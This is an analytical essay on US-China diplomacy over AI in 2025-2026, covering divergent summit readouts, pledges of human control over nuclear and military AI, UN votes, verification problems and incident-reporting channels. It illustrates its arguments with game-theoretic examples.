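Whenever the pledge goes ahead, the record shows that the benefit is equally likely to exceed the cost or to equal it. For example, if she said the benefit was 1/2 and he recommended the pledge, the cost could be 0 or 1/2. Congress sees an even chance that the pledge is worthwhile and has no grounds to object. The officials get the outcome they want in all six cases, and a leak of the whole exchange would not change that. A president who received only the recommendation could truthfully say that he never knew the pledge was marginal.

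Antic and colleagues show that the result also holds when the benefit and the cost can each take any value from 0 to 1 and the speakers will accept a proposal whose cost exceeds its benefit by up to some fixed amount. However large that amount is, some conversation gets the speakers what they want. The conversation needs at least three rounds, and one four-round version works for every level of disagreement, so the officials don't need to know exactly how far Congress differs from them.

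The method can fail if the observer is stricter. In the nine-case example, a Congress that demanded a 60 percent chance would object every time the officials recommended the pledge. The method can also fail if the speakers and the observer disagree about how much each piece of information matters.

The model assumes that the speakers share the same aims, so it fits two agencies of one government better than it fits Washington and Beijing. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier with whom he set up the AI dialogue, may both want a channel that hawks at home dislike, but each also wants an advantage over the other. The model still helps explain why diplomats like the phrase "risks and benefits", which both governments used to describe the subject of their talks. A hawk who reads it can't tell whether the talks are harmless conversation or the first step toward a limit on American companies.

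The drawback is that the observer never learns which it was. Antic and colleagues conclude that open records may not be enough to stop biased decisions, because careful speakers can conceal what matters even when everything they say is on the record. A foreign government reading the same record would learn no more from it than Congress does.

### Two accounts of one meeting

After a meeting, governments usually publish separate summaries, called readouts, and each can stress what its public wants to hear. When Joe Biden met Xi in November 2023, the White House reported that the leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese account, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) judged vaguer, listed AI as an area for cooperation beside subjects such as counternarcotics.

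In May 2026, Beijing was more forthcoming than Washington about AI talks. China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House hadn't formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

Each government had reason not to look as if it had conceded. Before the September summit in Washington, Trump dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race. Chinese state-backed media called similar warnings from Anthropic's chief executive fearmongering meant to help the United States. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews report, describes both reactions and quotes what the two governments then published in English.

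| | White House, September 25 | Chinese government, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
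| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Likely audience (inferred) | Trump's supporters, American AI companies | The Chinese public, governments that want AI under control |

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) appeared shortly before midnight in Washington. A little over four hours later, Xinhua, China's state news agency, released the Chinese text, *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), which uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence, 人工智能, throughout. The two texts otherwise match so closely that officials probably agreed on a common draft and each side then put in its own name for the technology.

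The White House also claimed that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", and Mint noted that China neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account. The reply avoided embarrassing Trump without committing China to his term. On September 28, spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and called for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The UN remark was probably aimed at governments that fear Washington and Beijing will settle the rules between themselves, though this too is an inference.

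The governments make a similar adjustment when they describe the whole relationship. In May, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported Beijing's wording as "respect, fairness and reciprocity". By November 10, Bessent preferred "balance and reciprocity". "Respect" suggests to Chinese readers that Washington treats China as an equal, while "balance" probably reminds Americans of the trade deficit.

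The more serious gap in September was that neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody knew what would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Experts who spoke to VOA in October expected different triggers. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American company's agent copied records from a Chinese health portal without disrupting it, Washington would have to report this by Triolo's standard but perhaps not by Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents.

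Separate readouts hide very little from professionals, because anyone can compare two English texts, and reporters did so within a day. The method works mainly on people who read only one account, which includes most voters. It also makes a readout less useful as evidence, because outsiders can't be sure whether a sentence is missing because the leaders disagreed, never raised the subject, or included one who preferred not to mention it.

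Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military use. It attributes even this general principle to Xi alone, although it says both sides "agreed" to a planned action plan for the relationship. Beijing had also kept AI and military matters apart in September, when it listed the AI dialogue as one of eight outcomes but put a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries after the list, with no mention of AI.

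Still, Chinese readouts omit a great deal. The November one did not directly mention the wars in Iran and Ukraine, as HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* noted, though Trump had brought up Iran in his opening remarks. Suppose an analyst initially sees a 60 percent chance that Xi agreed to what Bessent described. If Beijing would have published such an agreement 30 percent of the time, its absence lowers the estimate only to 51 percent, compared with 23 percent if Beijing would have published it 80 percent of the time.

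It is hard to judge how likely Beijing is to publish the military agreement. Beijing likes to appear responsible about AI, which is a reason to publish, but it may not want to commit its armed forces publicly before its generals have accepted a definition. In late November, VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks had included the agreement, and Beijing doesn't appear to have confirmed it in any other form.

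### Who speaks, and where

A government can control how firmly a promise binds it by choosing who makes it. Suppose a government would gain 6 by breaking a pledge. If it made the pledge in a signed joint statement, breaking it would do 10 in damage to its reputation, so it would keep its word. If a minister made the pledge in an interview, the government might be able to disown it two times out of three, which would reduce the expected damage to about 3.3, so it would break the pledge. A rival can make the same calculation, so it will believe the minister less than the signed statement.

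Bessent leads the administration's relations with China, which gives him some authority to report what Xi agreed to. But the secretary of war, not the Treasury secretary, must update the rules on autonomous weapons. If the secretary of war had made the same promise, or put it into a directive, officers and arms suppliers would have learned much more from it. The administration was happy for people to hear Bessent's version, and Rapid Response 47, an account that promotes Trump's policies, posted the quotation on the day of the interview. But when the Epoch Times, which Frudd wrote for, asked the White House about the agreement, it got no answer before publication.

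On November 10, Bessent had spoken to a different audience, the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. In prepared remarks, he warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. He also promised that the two governments would exchange ideas on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Listeners who wanted toughness and those who wanted cooperation could each have found something to quote.

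Trump's own remarks varied more. In his speech to the APEC summit in Shenzhen, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" SI. Interfax-Ukraine reported that he added that the United States would not let this happen. It also reported his warning that SI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements to manage carefully. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". In Washington on November 20, he announced "joint guardrails".

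| Date | Speaker and channel | Message on AI | Likely audience (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 10 | Bessent, speech in New York | "No illusions", but human judgment in command | Business and policy figures who favor ties with China, and their critics |
| November 16 | Commerce Department, interim rule | Tighter controls on advanced chips and remote access to them | Congress, opponents of chip sales, Chinese AI companies |
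| November 19 | Trump, APEC speech | Against "globalist regulation" | AI companies, investors, his supporters |
| November 19 | Xi, state media readout | AI always under human control | The Chinese public, other governments |
| November 19 | Trump, NBC | Some minimal limits are good | American voters worried about AI |
| November 20 | Bessent, CNBC | No major military operation without a human | Investors, Americans worried about autonomous weapons |
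| November 20 | Trump, White House news conference | "Joint guardrails", but "whoever wins SI wins" | All of the above |

Some of these messages are easier to reconcile than they seem. CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could join China in limiting military AI and still win the AI race. He replied that these were "two very different" matters. He had a point, because requiring a person to approve every strike doesn't require any company to slow its research. Trump's remarks are harder to reconcile. He may have meant that he would accept modest rules agreed with Xi but not rules written by an international body. Someone who heard only the APEC speech would have had little reason to expect that joint guardrails were coming.

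The chip rule was the only one of these messages that had a direct effect. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Fudan researchers had already named chip exports as the test of sincerity that was easiest for them to check. A Chinese analyst who shared their view would have given more weight to the rule than to any of the speeches.

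The speakers' choice of channel did little to keep their messages from attentive foreigners. VOA, which the US government funds, first published its article on Bessent's claim in Mandarin. Chinese readers could learn from an American source both that Xi had supposedly made a military commitment and that it was not in writing. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, seems to have easily combined the American messages. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), he concluded that Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead.

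### Haste, poor coordination and translation

Much of this could have happened without any plan to tell different audiences different things. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour and had to cover trade, Iran, Taiwan and AI. The two presidents could easily have informally agreed on a general principle that Bessent then put into words on television the next day. His three versions sound more like unscripted remarks than a text checked by lawyers.

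Haste explains the loose wording better than it explains the lack of a document. Bessent had announced nine days before the meeting that human judgment would be on the agenda, so officials had time to prepare a sentence. On the day of the meeting, China, Russia and the United States also published a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". That declaration repeated an older formula, which takes less work than writing a new rule for AI. But if both governments had badly wanted a written military pledge on AI, they could probably have produced a short one.

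The chip rule came out three days before Trump met Xi. According to Bloomberg's report in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, so Bessent's own department was tightening controls while he prepared for the talks. That makes poor coordination between departments a less likely explanation for the timing, even though Bessent had recently criticized the Commerce Department for failing to put a company called Megaspeed International on a trade blacklist. A spying scandal around the chipmaker Nvidia had increased the pressure to act, so the administration may have been thinking mostly of critics at home and accepted the bad timing.

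Carelessness seems the most likely explanation for some of Trump's claims about Xi. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and that "that is China's position also", as quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House on September 24, Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took as a sign that he was open to setting boundaries. Deliberately attributing the opposite view to Xi would have been poor strategy, since he was about to contradict it in public.

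That record also affects how far to trust Bessent's claim. In September, the administration described Beijing's position on at least four points. Chinese texts confirmed two of them, the dialogue and the incident channel, but not that China wanted AI left alone or that it had agreed to say "super intelligence". American accounts of what Xi has accepted seem most reliable where both governments expected to publish something. That wasn't the case for the military point, so the 60 percent starting estimate above may be too high.

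Translation can explain only small differences. In the fuller English version of Beijing's reply about the term SI, carried by Mint, China "attaches importance to" the American position. Reuters shortened this to say that Beijing "valued" the American term, in a report NDTV ran as *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue*. Boursorama's *La Chine et les États-Unis conviennent de lancer un dialogue sur l'IA* used "appréciait", which a French reader could take to mean that Beijing liked the term. A polite refusal to argue now read almost as approval. But the Chinese government's own English text also uses "AI", so the choice between the two terms was deliberate.

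A rival gains little by working out whether a promise was left vague deliberately or out of fatigue, because a promise with no agreed meaning reveals equally little either way. The rival can instead ask for the promise again in a form that is harder to misread. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and matching sentences about military operations in their two readouts would be far better evidence than the CNBC interview. If Beijing leaves the subject out again, the omission will be more significant than it was in Shenzhen, because its officials will have had weeks to respond to a widely reported claim.

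Even with matching sentences, the two governments would need to agree on what the words mean. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a Chinese scholar's proposal for talks on terminology and risk frameworks, along with joint exercises and communication about incidents. She calls a sweeping agreement between the two countries "unrealistic" and warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. If the governments defined "incident" and "major operation" together, an officer on either side would know when to call. But the governments would also lose the freedom to interpret the words differently, which may be what allowed them to agree.

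## Which pledges of AI restraint can hold before every audience

Defining "major operation" precisely would make the Shenzhen promise easier to check, but some audiences that now like it would probably object. Other pledges of AI restraint involve the same trade-off to different degrees. The table compares five of them.

| Pledge | Audiences it reassures | Audiences it alarms | What an insincere state would lose by making it | Can anyone check? |
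|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | The public, most states, rivals a little | Almost none | Almost nothing | No, launch procedures are secret |
| Humans take part in major military action | Rivals who fear a sudden attack, voters worried about autonomous weapons | Allies close to an enemy, some officers | Little while "major" has no definition | Rarely, perhaps by investigating a strike afterwards |
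| Limits on autonomous weapons | Most UN members, campaigners, states that can't build them | Armed forces, arms makers, exposed allies | Weapons it plans to field | Partly, since drones are visible but their software isn't |
| Incident warnings and exchange of testing practice | Rivals, operators of banks and hospitals | Companies that fear disclosure, hawks who fear leaks | Some trust each time a hidden incident comes out | Partly, since victims may trace an incident |
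| A pause or ceiling on frontier training | Critics of the AI companies, states that are behind | Companies, investors, hawks | Its lead, or its chance of catching up | Partly, since data centers are visible but what runs in them isn't |

### The nuclear promise and the year before it

A pledge to keep AI away from nuclear launches looked like an easy place to start when Joe Biden prepared to meet Xi Jinping in November 2023. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) quoted Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, who expected any agreement with China to be "low-hanging fruit" and thought "even the craziest dictator" could probably accept this pledge.

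At their summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi didn't agree to keep a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* offered two possible reasons. The United States had already made that promise on its own in 2022, so it had nothing new to give China in return. People also tend to value a proposal less when an adversary makes it, a bias known as reactive devaluation.

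China held out for another year. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four people who attended talks in Geneva in 2024 and said the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. In May a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to match the promise the United States had made with Britain and France, Fox News reported. In September China declined to sign a nonbinding text with similar language at a summit in Seoul, according to Fortune (2024). In October the Biden administration issued a memorandum that prohibited using AI to bypass existing nuclear launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024).

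On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing that decision to AI, and called the statement a basic principle to build on (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

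The promise took surprisingly long if neither side had planned automated launches. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, attributes the delay partly to another audience, Russia. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China would reveal a difference with Moscow by agreeing with Washington. He adds that Chinese officials are inherently skeptical of American proposals to reduce risk.

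Suppose that signing would harm China's relations with Russia by 1 unit, whatever China's plans for its own missiles. A Chinese government that valued cooperation with Washington at 2 units would sign, and one that valued it at 0.5 would refuse. Washington could learn from the signature that Beijing wanted to cooperate, but not how Beijing controls its missiles. Sullivan helped negotiate the statement and has some reason to emphasize how hard it was to get, but the refusals in Woodside and Seoul support his account.

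The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, although *Fears of an AI breakthrough* describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The promise by the United States, Britain and France is broader, covering "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. Under the Lima wording, AI could still interpret the radar data a president relies on when deciding to launch, and a president who ordered a strike because the software mistook birds for missiles would not have broken the promise.

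### Why wide agreement tends to empty a pledge

Every pledge rules out some actions, and an audience objects if it wants the government to be able to take one of them. Allies want missile defenses that react in seconds, generals want drones that keep working when an enemy jams the radio, and companies want to train larger models. If a government exempts every action that an important audience would defend, its pledge rules out only things that nobody wanted, and an unrestrained government could make the same pledge just as easily.

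The next table gives illustrative numbers for this, using the 40 percent prior from earlier examples. Restrained governments also become less willing to make the more demanding pledges because their allies, voters and companies would punish them for doing so.

| Pledge | Restrained governments that would make it | Unrestrained governments that would make it | Rival's belief after hearing it | Chance that the rival ever hears it |
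|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | 100% | 95% | 41% | 97% |
| Humans take part in "major" actions, undefined | 90% | 80% | 43% | 84% |
| Limits on autonomous weapons, with inspections | 30% | 10% | 67% | 18% |
| A verified ceiling on frontier training | 5% | 0.5% | 87% | 2% |

A rival would learn most from the pledges it is least likely to hear.

This argument assumes that some important audience wants whatever an unrestrained government wants to do. That is usually true, because generals and contractors support weapons programs. But a dictator who distrusts his generals might want a machine that can launch missiles without them. His generals, his neighbors and the public would all welcome a promise not to build one, and keeping it would mean giving up something he wanted. If he could build the machine secretly, other states would still learn nothing from the promise,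 because he could make it and build the machine anyway. If the generals were likely to find out, he might refuse to promise, and other states could then learn something from a pledge that every audience liked. Such rulers are probably rare, which is why the table assumes that 95 percent of unrestrained governments would make the nuclear pledge.

### Texts that many states will sign

China's narrow 2018 proposal on autonomous weapons fits the argument closely. It would have banned only weapons that were lethal, fully autonomous throughout a mission, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate in their effects, and able to learn beyond what their makers expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, because it might kill their own troops.

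The US-led Political Declaration on military AI, launched in The Hague in February 2023 and revised that November, is more useful but asks for little beyond what a well-run military would want anyway. Endorsing states say that they should review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, train its operators, test it throughout its life, and be able to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. They also agree that its use should fall "within a responsible human chain of command and control", according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's copy of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The Declaration isn't binding, bans no weapons and provides for no inspections. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* notes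 that endorsers also acknowledge that people interpret AI and autonomy in different ways.

By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. They included Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia. The February draft had contained a stronger promise on nuclear weapons, which the United States shared with two nuclear-armed allies, Britain and France. The United States dropped it to attract more signatures. Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that many states welcomed the sentence but that Washington removed it so that it wouldn't become "a stumbling block", Lawfare reported.

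The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) also lost the support of major powers. The United States and China both endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Nearly 100 countries took part in the second, in Seoul in September 2024, which produced the text on human control of nuclear weapons that China didn't sign. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only a minority of the countries present endorsed the final document, and the United States and China did not.

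At the United Nations, the states with the most to give up often vote against restraint. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states, voted no. China did not vote against it. Most of the 118 supporters have no nuclear weapons, so they could vote yes without changing anything they did. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, names this divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as one of the resolution's limits.

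The three Western powers voted against a principle close to one they had already declared. The resolution's phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" probably wasn't the main obstacle. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three after other nuclear votes that autumn, said that they shared the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the resolution's wider scope, or to other states telling them how to run their command systems. In either case, a vote against a UN resolution on human control is poor evidence that a government wants automated launches.

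The United States explained its position more fully on a companion resolution about military AI in general, which the Netherlands and South Korea proposed. It had voted for a similar text in 2024. In November 2025 it joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting no, although the resolution's main practical result was a three-day meeting to exchange views. The American delegation said the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It also called any attempt to decide the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty" (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Ten days earlier, it had told the same committee that AI would make arms control agreements more trustworthy (United States, 2025, *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International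 Security*).

In February 2026 the United States opposed an even milder proposal, a panel of 40 scientists to study AI's effects. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States, according to the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. American allies in Europe and Asia voted yes, as did China and Russia. The US representative, Lauren Lovelace, said Washington wouldn't cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

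Votes on autonomous weapons have been similarly lopsided. In 2023 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution by 164 to 5, with China among the eight states that abstained. Russia voted no and complained that the text undermined work under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. In 2025 the committee passed another resolution by 156 to 5, again with eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

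The convention that Russia defended makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block them. At its review conference in Geneva in November 2026, more than 100 states favored a new treaty. According to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cited *The Guardian*, Russia dragged out the talks and the United States didn't support binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Both governments that wanted a treaty and governments that wanted two more years to build drones could accept that outcome.

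### What a weak pledge can still do

The best defense of such pledges is that they can help states coordinate even when nobody learns what type of government made them. Suppose that two nuclear powers each get 5 if both keep people in charge of launches and 3 if both automate. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state keeps people in charge, a state expects 5*p* from doing the same and 3 + *p* from automating, so it will keep people in charge only if *p* is at least 75 percent.

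If each state sees a 70 percent chance that the other will refrain from automating, both automate out of fear, although both would prefer that neither did. A joint statement that raises each state's estimate to 80 percent would change both decisions.

The game theorist Robert Aumann objected to this kind of reasoning in 1990. In the example, a state that secretly plans to automate gets 4 if the other state keeps people in charge and only 3 if the other state automates, so it would make the same statement as a state that plans to keep people in charge. The statement therefore gives the other state no logical reason to raise its estimate. In practice, it may still help by drawing attention to the outcome both states prefer, but neither can rely on that.

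Aumann's objection is much weaker for incident warnings. If an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington wants Beijing to know it was an accident, and Beijing wants to avoid retaliating over a mistake. Neither gains from confusion about whom to call or what a message means. A government might still call a deliberate attack an accident, so the channel would be most useful for incidents that the caller reports before the victim finds them.

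The Lima statement seems to have influenced expectations somewhat. In 2024 Sullivan admitted he had no assurance that Trump would implement it. In May 2026 industry insiders nevertheless cited it as a model when advising the Trump administration to seek targeted deals with Beijing, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. Six months later Bessent claimed a broader understanding about military operations. The Lima statement may have made that claim easier to accept, although alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model probably did more to revive the talks.

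Speaking publicly can also keep a speaker honest, as in the cheap-talk model, if some listener would punish a false pledge. But that listener has to find out that the pledge was false, and outsiders are unlikely to discover how a government processes missile warnings. TechRadar noted that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the November understanding on major military action.

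Incidents are easier to detect because they have victims. If victims can trace half of all incidents to their source, a state that hides four has a 94 percent chance of being exposed at least once. An insincere government could easily pledge to warn others of incidents, but its reputation would become harder to keep as it hid more of them.

### Conflicting interests and the price of inspection

Governments may make weak pledges for reasons that have little to do with the number of audiences. They may want the weapons, or they may want limits but be unable to verify them without exposing secrets. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough monitoring to reveal cheating, but that monitoring also reveals information that could help the other side in a war. They find evidence of this problem in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers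 between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War. They estimate that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in the past two centuries.

Suppose each of two states would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if caught. Inspections deter cheating if they would catch it at least 40 percent of the time. The agreement is worth 3 to each state, but every 10 percentage points of detection expose secrets worth 0.8. Neither state will accept a detection rate above 37.5 percent, so they can't reach a deal even though both would prefer mutual restraint. If a less revealing method exposed only 0.5 per 10 points, each would accept a rate of up to 60 percent, making a deal possible.

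AI may make the problem worse. Sullivan points out that missiles and warheads have signatures that outsiders can detect, while counting algorithms and finding out what each can do is much harder. A research laboratory and an army can also use the same model. An inspector who could confirm that a targeting system always waits for an officer's approval would probably also learn how to delay or deceive it.

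At Woodside in 2023, the United States asked China for a nonbinding sentence, without inspections, so fear of exposing secrets can't easily explain why China refused. A wish to automate launches doesn't explain it well either, since China accepted the principle of human control a year later. Russia's opposition is a more plausible reason, which supports the explanation based on multiple audiences. But the Chinese delegation's behavior in Geneva suggests that China may also have been holding out for concessions on chips. In that case, the refusal came from a conflict of interest over chips rather than nuclear weapons.

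The American reversal at the UN followed a change of government in Washington. Between 2024 and 2025, the two military AI resolutions changed little, and algorithms remained about as hard to inspect. The new vote fits both the government's own preference for national control and its supporters' dislike of international regulation, so we can't tell from the vote alone which explains it. But the vote against the scientific panel put Washington at odds with nearly all its allies, so it wasn't trying to please them.

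Conflicting interests explain most of the record on autonomous weapons. States in Geneva couldn't agree even to start negotiating a binding treaty, long before any inspections would have begun. Coe and Vaynman could reply that governments foresaw the inspection problem and saw no point in starting. But if Russia and the United States still refused to negotiate when compliance could be checked without revealing how the weapons work, their desire for the weapons would be the better explanation.

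The Political Declaration offers the clearest evidence that addressing more audiences weakens a text. Its proposed sentence on nuclear weapons required no inspections and repeated a promise the United States had already made, but Washington deleted it after consulting more governments. But some of those governments may have wanted to keep the option of automation. Lawfare could not identify which states besides China had objected, or why.

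Secrecy and the audience problem can also overlap. Coe and Vaynman focus on the danger that the monitoring side will exploit what it learns. Iraq may also have feared that Iran would learn the same facts. A state that could admit inspectors without informing third countries would still risk exploitation by the monitoring side, but it wouldn't have to worry about how its neighbors would react.

### Answers to calls for a pause

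In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay that society shouldn't accept a "handover" to AI and that researchers must leave their default path. Representative Ansari shared the essay and urged Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported. Both governments had already taken positions at the UN that make an agreed pause unlikely.

At the Security Council in September, the US representative firmly opposed both global governance of AI development and handing responsibility to international organizations, according to CNews, a Russian technology news site. Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and intended to stay ahead. China called for limits and close cooperation on safety. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly and "digital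 hegemony".

These answers are poor evidence of either government's intentions. A leading state has reason to reject a pause even if it doesn't plan to misuse its advantage, since a pause would let others catch up. A state that is behind has reason to support limits even if it wouldn't observe them, since the leader would have to give up more. If all leaders refuse and all followers agree, listeners learn only which states think they are ahead. They would learn much more from a surprising answer, such as an offer from the leader to slow down.

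Each side also suspects that the other's proposals are designed to hold it back. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough*, Sullivan says that Chinese officials naturally regard American proposals for limits "as being a trap". Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, doubted Chinese claims to have little interest in artificial general intelligence. The same report describes a fear in Washington that Beijing will use its disadvantage to win concessions, as many Americans think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

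Verification would be difficult even if the United States and China both wanted a ceiling. China says it is concentrating on practical applications, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said Americans wonder whether this hides a secret program "in the mountains somewhere". Satellites may find a very large data center, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

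### Ways to widen what a government can declare

A reciprocal pledge commits both sides to hold back, so it can reassure hawks at home and allies who fear that their protector will fall behind. But a government that has already made a promise on its own has less to trade, as the United States found with nuclear command. Reciprocity is also risky when neither side can see what the other is doing. If each government has a 10 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and would then stop complying, their agreement has only about a 35 percent chance of lasting five years.

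A narrow scope gives fewer audiences a reason to object, which is why industry insiders favored targeted deals, but it doesn't guarantee agreement. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, for a Russian resolution that explicitly excluded military uses of AI. CNews reported that Western states particularly resisted its provisions on sharing technology and preventing a few companies and states from monopolizing AI.

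A narrow pledge can still have substance, unless negotiators reduce it to banning things neither side wants to do. The United States and China could promise, for example, that for one year no drone in the Taiwan Strait would fire without an officer's approval. This would cover a tiny share of military AI, but it would rule out something either navy might otherwise want to do. Taiwan and Japan would have reason to worry about it, and the United States and China would have to decide how to verify it.

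Joint statements with allies can also help a pledge hold. An ally that signs the pledge has less reason to feel abandoned, and the government making it would damage more relationships by breaking it. If a government would gain 5 from breaking a promise and lose 3 with each ally that had signed it, it would take two co-signers to deter it. Close allies may also know more about a government's command systems than it could safely show a rival, so they could partly verify that it is keeping the pledge. The rival would have to trust those allies to report violations, which would be hard for Beijing if the allies were London and Paris.

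Britain and France are unusual among American allies because they have their own nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea depend more on American protection, so their signatures would be better evidence that a pledge leaves allies secure. But if they signed because they feared being drawn into an American war and wanted the limits, the rival would have less reason to believe the pledge.

Company commitments matter most for frontier AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* reports that, after Silicon Valley protested Bessent's advice that the government review new models, the White House assured companies in May 2026 that any review would be strictly voluntary. Beijing would have to judge whether each company would stay in a voluntary scheme when a competitor was about to release a better model.

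Companies could more easily promise to report serious incidents than to stop training. A report might embarrass a firm, but it wouldn't make the firm fall behind its competitors, and other firms would benefit from learning what went wrong. The firm also holds the logs that show what its system did. If American and Chinese companies kept these logs in a common format and disclosed only the part relevant to an incident, each government could check some of the other's warnings without inspecting an entire model. Both governments would still need to trust that the companies hadn't altered the logs.
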